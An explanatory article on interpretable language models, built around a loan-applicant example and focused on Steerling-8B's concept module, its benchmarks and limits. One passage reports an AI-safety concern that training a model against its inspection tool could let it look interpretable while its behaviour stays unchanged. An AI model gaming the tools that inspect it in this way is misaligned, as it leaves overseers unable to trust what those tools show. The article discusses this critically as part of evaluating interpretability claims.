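A language model can also write rules as computer code. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, show a small Gemini model up to 100 labelled examples at a time and ask it for one rule. Their software tests the rule on all the training data, gives it a weight, and picks the next examples mainly from those that the rules so far get wrong. The finished model adds up the weights of the rules that match, usually from a list of about 5 to 14, and runs without a language model. A rule for the loan letters might look like this:

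```python
def covers(letter):
    return "missed" in letter and "payment" in letter \
        and "never missed" not in letter
```

Anyone who can read basic code can see what this does and that it would misjudge the sentence "I have never, as far as I know, missed a payment."

On five spam and sentiment datasets, with 750 training texts each, the method was wrong 16.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for an older rule-learning program restricted to the same kinds of condition. On tables, including credit and COMPAS data, it did better than the older program with little data, but not with 2,000 examples. Most of the comparisons are with other readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by replacing its language model. Kumar and colleagues warn that good benchmark results don't make such rules suitable for decisions about individuals.

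In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, a method that Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2023, the language model writes a new program for each question and a computer runs it to get the answer. If the applicant attaches his bank statements, the model might write:

```python
income = 2400
rent = 900
other_debts = 350
left_over = income - rent - other_debts   # 1150
approve = 270 <= 0.25 * left_over         # 270 <= 287.50, so True
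```

The answer has to follow from what the model wrote, which is not the case in an ordinary chain of thought. If the rent is really 1,100, somebody can correct that line and see the limit fall to 237.50. That is below the monthly repayment of 270, so the answer becomes "no".

But the program doesn't show why the language model wrote it that way. The model might have left out a debt, or set the limit at 25% for this applicant and 20% for one with a different name. To keep the limit consistent, the lender can write the last two lines itself, use the same two lines for every applicant, and let the model fill in only the first three. The result is a concept bottleneck with amounts of money in place of yes-or-no answers.

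### Why this works for decisions but not for advice

All these designs require the lender to know the possible answers in advance, and most also require past cases to learn from. The decision to approve or refuse a loan meets these conditions. The lender can even fill in the refusal letter from a template, since the reasons are already in the table.

If the applicant writes back to ask how he should deal with his debts, the model has no fixed set of replies to choose from, and no short list of questions covers everything a good reply might depend on. As Madsen and colleagues explain, models that write text through a bottleneck of named concepts therefore need a second, unnamed channel for whatever those concepts miss. What passes through that channel has no ready explanation.

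Even for a decision, the three questions can miss something important, such as a better-paid job that the applicant starts next month. The lender could add a fourth, "Does the letter mention anything important that the other questions don't cover?", and send every "yes" to a loan officer. A mistaken "yes" would take up a few minutes of the officer's time, but a mistaken "no" could leave the applicant without a loan, so the officer should also read a sample of the letters that got a "no".

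## Can a large language model be built to be explainable?

An applicant who asks how to deal with his debts needs a model that can write about anything, so a few fixed questions and a formula won't help him. Several groups have tried to build such models with parts that people can interpret. The most ambitious, Steerling-8B, splits every prediction exactly into contributions from named topics, unnamed topics and a remainder, which no ordinary language model does. But the split explains only the last step of the computation, and Steerling performs worse than most of the similar-sized models its makers compare it with.

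### Smaller experiments

In 2023, John Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack, a language model that gives each token 16 fixed lists of numbers, called sense vectors. To make a prediction, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. Researchers can look up which words a sense vector makes more likely, and the context changes only how strongly it does so. They found one that linked the names of certain jobs to "he" or "she", and could reduce the model's bias by giving it less weight. The Backpack had 170 million parameters and predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. However, an ordinary transformer computes the weights. If a letter says "I have never missed a payment", the transformer may give some senses of "missed" less weight, but we can't look up why.

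In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable by forcing nearly all the weights in small transformers to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For some simple tasks in Python code, they then removed every part the network didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes quoted text with the right mark. It detects the opening mark and whether it is single or double, then copies this information to the end. The circuit can do the task alone, and the network can't do it without the circuit, which is unusually good evidence for an explanation. But the method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, which is far too much for a model that could advise the applicant.

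A 2026 design called PRISM instead makes the link between its predictions and the training data readable. According to Madsen and colleagues, it builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. It finds the relevant examples about 500 times faster than methods that estimate how each training text influenced the model. PRISM and the Backpack models are much smaller than Steerling.

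Converting a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further, would be cheaper. Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to RoBERTa this way, but the resulting model only sorted texts into classes. In 2024, Andreas Madsen and others fine-tuned models on texts with some words blanked out, so that blanking out a word later would fairly test its importance. A lender could fine-tune an open model this way on its old letters. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from fine-tuning, because it has to rearrange what the model has already learned, so they built explainability into Steerling's training from the start.

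### How Steerling forms a logit

Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B in February 2026 and released its parameters and code. The model has 8 billion parameters and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts blank, and the model fills in its highest-confidence token first, then the next highest, until the block is complete.

Most of Steerling is a transformer that computes hidden states in the usual way. What is new is the concept module, which sits between the last hidden state and the logits. It has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones that the model learned by itself. Each concept has a fixed direction, a list of 4,096 numbers. For every token, two small networks estimate from the last hidden state how active each concept is. The module keeps the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones, multiplies each direction by its activity, and adds up the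 results. Whatever is left of the hidden state is the residual:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

A token's logit is this hidden state multiplied by a row of the output matrix, so it is a sum of the same three parts. The contribution of a single concept is

contribution = activity × (direction · output row)

Here is an invented example, in which a model of this kind has to answer the loan letter with "refuse" or "approve":

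| Part of the last hidden state | Adds to "refuse" | Adds to "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments (named) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Personal loans (named) | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| All unnamed concepts | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| Residual | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Logit | 4.7 | 3.2 |

If we remove the late payments at this layer, we know without running the model again that the logit of "refuse" falls from 4.7 to exactly 2.6. This holds only if we leave the residual at 0.4. The residual is whatever the concepts don't cover, so software that recalculated it after the removal would add the missing 2.1 to it, and the logit would still be 4.7.

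The late payments make the largest contribution to "refuse", but they hardly affect the decision, because they add nearly as much to "approve". Between these two answers, the probability of refusal is 82%. It falls to 79% without the late payments and to 60% without the unnamed concepts. A lender that copied the top item from the list into its refusal letter would give the applicant the wrong reason, and it couldn't give the right one because those concepts have no names.

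For a longer reply, Steerling's software adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a passage and ranks the concepts by their totals. This ranking has the same weakness, since a concept can score highly without making the passage more likely than an alternative.

### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues add three terms to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction error + concept error + reconstruction error + overlap

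The concept error is high when the named concepts' activity doesn't match labels on the training text. The reconstruction error trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss. The last term penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. During training, the software randomly switches off the residual to limit how much the model relies on it.

The researchers therefore had to label more than a trillion tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, first wrote about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and the Mistral model named the remaining groups. The researchers then trained a smaller model to assign these names as labels to about 11 billion passages. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage of perhaps 150 tokens, but not where.

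Many of these labels are loose. When the Mistral model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new passages, the average score was 2.94 out of 5. A 3 meant that the concept was moderately present, and the researchers accepted scores as low as 2, which could mean a passing mention. The model's scores may be slightly too low, because people who rated a small sample of the earlier tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher.

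People also checked the concepts and their names. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Mistral model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The names are therefore mostly sensible, but the study tested them on groups of texts, before Steerling had learned anything from those texts. It doesn't show whether Steerling's direction for "late payments" really represents late payments.

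For that, the researchers took the tokens each direction makes most likely and had the Mistral model rate how well they fitted the name. The version trained to follow instructions averaged 3.81 out of 5, where 4 meant that the tokens mostly fitted. The Mistral model had also written the tags and named the concepts, so it could have made the same mistake at every stage.

### Blanks the model has seen before

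Steerling's training also gives it a way to represent a missing word. The training software replaced random tokens with a blank, from a few to nearly all of them, and the model had to predict the originals. We can therefore blank out "two payments" in the loan letter without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which meets Madsen and colleagues' condition of validity. The later training to follow instructions still used blanks in people's messages, so the condition should hold for prompts as well.

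The model may still infer a blanked-out word from the surrounding text. In a letter about a loan, for example, it may well guess "payments" in "I missed two ____ last spring". If the probability of refusal doesn't change, the word may be unimportant, or the model may have filled it in. To find out whether the missed payments mattered, the lender should blank out everything that reveals them.

Steerling's own word scores use integrated gradients, with the blank as the baseline, so they don't directly give the result of this test. Madsen and colleagues write that the path from the blank to the word runs through states the model was trained on, but this seems true only of the path's two ends. Training used whole blanks and whole words, and the method also evaluates mixtures of the two.

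### Does explainability make the model worse?

Madsen and colleagues claim that explainability has a small, fixed cost that doesn't grow with the model. They trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, which fill in blanks as Steerling does, with and without the concept module. They then fitted curves to predict the loss of larger models:

| Type of model | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Estimated lowest possible loss (90% interval) |
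|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The last column gives the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Losses are comparable within each pair, but not between next-token and diffusion models.

The gap between the two models in each pair narrows as compute increases, instead of staying constant, because the models with concepts improve faster. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the concept library, which is the same size in every model and so makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only about 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks with size, which makes the improvement look steeper than it would be for large models. Their explanation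 is more likely than the literal reading of the estimates, in which an explainable model would eventually predict text better than an ordinary one.

The intervals are also very wide. For diffusion models with concepts, the lowest possible loss could be anywhere from 0.14 to 2.47, so they could have a large advantage over ordinary diffusion models or a moderate disadvantage. The researchers describe their experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list for these comparisons run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. Steerling took 7.6 × 10²², about 760 times as much as the largest ordinary models in the comparison. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 they had predicted from the small models. The small models therefore predicted the performance of a model with concepts reasonably well, but this doesn't show how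 much better Steerling would have been without them. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a model without concepts of the same size, trained in the same way.

The results suggest that the penalty for making a model explainable didn't grow over the range of model sizes tested. Rapid growth would have made the approach hopeless for larger models. But the results aren't enough to conclude that the penalty is small and fixed at any scale.

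The claim that larger models are easier to understand is also only partly convincing. In the small models, four measures of explainability improved with compute, including how well the directions matched their names. But Steerling fell slightly short of the main forecasts for two of the four. When it learned to follow instructions, the measure of overlap between its named and unnamed concepts also rose from 1.55 to 2.86, which is worse than at the end of the first stage of training.

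### How Steerling compares with other models

The version of Steerling that follows instructions scored an average of 33.6% on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. These are the scores that Madsen and colleagues give for it and for similar-sized models from 2023 to 2025:

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 27.9% |
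| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 55.4% |

On these six tests, Steerling scores about 26% below the average of the other five models. The company reports that it comes within about 10% of the other models on average, but that figure is for the version before instruction training, on a different set of seven tests.

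Llama 3 had much more training, so its lead isn't surprising. LLaDA's 21-point lead is harder to explain, because LLaDA is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much compute. Explainability may not be the main reason for the gap. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's first training data contained too little mathematics and code, and that they blanked out too many tokens late in that stage. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model lost about a quarter of its best score before further training repaired the damage. A second attempt without these mistakes might do considerably better.

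The clearest evidence that making a model explainable directly reduces its performance comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, everything had to pass through the named and unnamed concepts, and the model's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short text, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%. The researchers kept the residual in Steerling, but Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several tests, so a large model may need it less once training is over.

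The module itself requires only modest computation and accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Training Steerling's first stage took 320 graphics processors about three weeks. It is harder to tell whether the approach would work for the most capable models. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 6,000 times as much as Steerling's. Newer models may have used more.

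### What the exact sum leaves out

Any set of concepts gives an exact sum if the residual includes whatever they don't cover. We could choose 160 directions at random and call one of them "late payments", and the parts would still add up to 4.7. The sum is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest.

Madsen and colleagues measure the first condition by the share of the logits' size that comes from concepts, which is 0.893 for the version that follows instructions. This share includes unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that 89% of a prediction is explained. In the invented example, concepts provide 4.3 of the 4.7 points for "refuse" (91%), but named concepts provide only 2.8 (60%). Named concepts provide 0.3 of the 1.5 points that separate "refuse" from "approve" (20%). The applicant needs this last figure, which the 0.893 share does not measure.

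The names describe topics, which usually aren't reasons. "Late payments" could be active in a letter from someone who has missed two payments and in one from someone who has never missed any. Anyone can use the letter to check the answer to the lender's earlier question, "Does he say he missed two or more payments?" We can't check in the same way whether an activity of 0.7 for "late payments" is correct, and leakage is possible here too.

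The sum also doesn't show how the network arrived at the concepts. Suppose "late payments" has an activity of 0.7 and adds 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 to the logit of "refuse". If the applicant had signed with a different name, the earlier layers might have given the concept an activity of 0.3, and it would have added only 0.9. In that case, 1.2 of the 2.1 would depend on his name, but the list would still attribute all of it to late payments. The library's 38 labels for references to demographic groups might reveal an explicit mention of religion, but they might not be active when a name affects the decision indirectly.

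A pseudonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a related objection. Its author suspects that training the model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The worry comes from AI safety, where many researchers warn against training a model on the tool meant to inspect it, because the model may learn to score well on the tool without changing what it does. The author was responding to the release announcement and asked specialists for their views.

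The objection is too strong for the last step, where removing a concept does change the logit by its stated contribution. There is also some evidence that the concepts affect whole texts. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the hidden states at several layers while Steerling wrote, and a language model scored how clearly the concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. The average score was 0.03 without the addition and 1.07 with it. But at that stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. After a second stage, the average rose to 1.25. Part of that stage taught Steerling to respond to such additions, but this probably explains little of the rise, because in a smaller experiment the score was 1.21 without that part and 1.24 with it. These results show that people can use the concepts to change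 what Steerling writes. They are weaker evidence that Steerling relies on the concepts in the same way when nobody interferes, particularly in the layers before the concept module.

### Similar training texts

For each passage it writes, Steerling can also show passages from its training data. The software converts the model's hidden states into a form that another model's search index can use, then looks for the most similar of about 11 billion passages. Guide Labs originally described these as the training data that "drove the output". In a later paper, Madsen and colleagues say that the search shows similarity, not influence.

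This matters if the applicant receives bad advice about his debts. The search might find an article that recommends the same thing, which could help someone check the advice. But Steerling might have given the same advice without that article, because it learned it from thousands of less similar texts. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without the article or estimate the effect of removing it. PRISM ties its predictions to training examples more directly, because its prototypes are part of the computation.

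### What its makers claim

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling "not a fully transparent model". Their definition of inherent interpretability covers specific questions about inputs, concepts and similar training texts, and they don't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. By that standard, their strongest result is the exact contribution of each concept at the last layer. An applicant who hears that a model is "inherently interpretable" could easily expect more than that.

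Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it has built a product called Clarity around Steerling. Its staff ran the experiments and chose the measures of explainability. Because the model is public, outsiders can repeat the benchmarks and check whether the concept names fit. Testing the claim about cost is harder, since it would require training large models with and without the concept module.

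### What can the user of a closed model do?

Steerling can't explain what another company's model did. If the lender gave Steerling a refusal that a rented model had written, Steerling would show which of its own concepts make that text likely, but the rented model might have written it for different reasons. The lender also can't add a concept module to a model whose parameters it doesn't have.

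An organization that rents a model can still use some of the ideas behind explainable-by-design models. For a loan decision, it can build a concept bottleneck around the rented model. When it tests how a phrase affects the prediction, it should replace the phrase with realistic wording rather than a blank, unless it knows that the model was trained on text with blanks.

The applicant can do a simple version of this himself. Suppose a chatbot advises him to combine his debts into one larger loan. He can ask the same question in new conversations, ten times mentioning his daughter's illness and ten times leaving it out. If the chatbot recommends the loan eight times when he mentions her illness and only twice when he doesn't, the illness probably affected the advice. He still won't know why, so before he signs anything he should work out the new loan's total cost and compare it with what he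 owes now.
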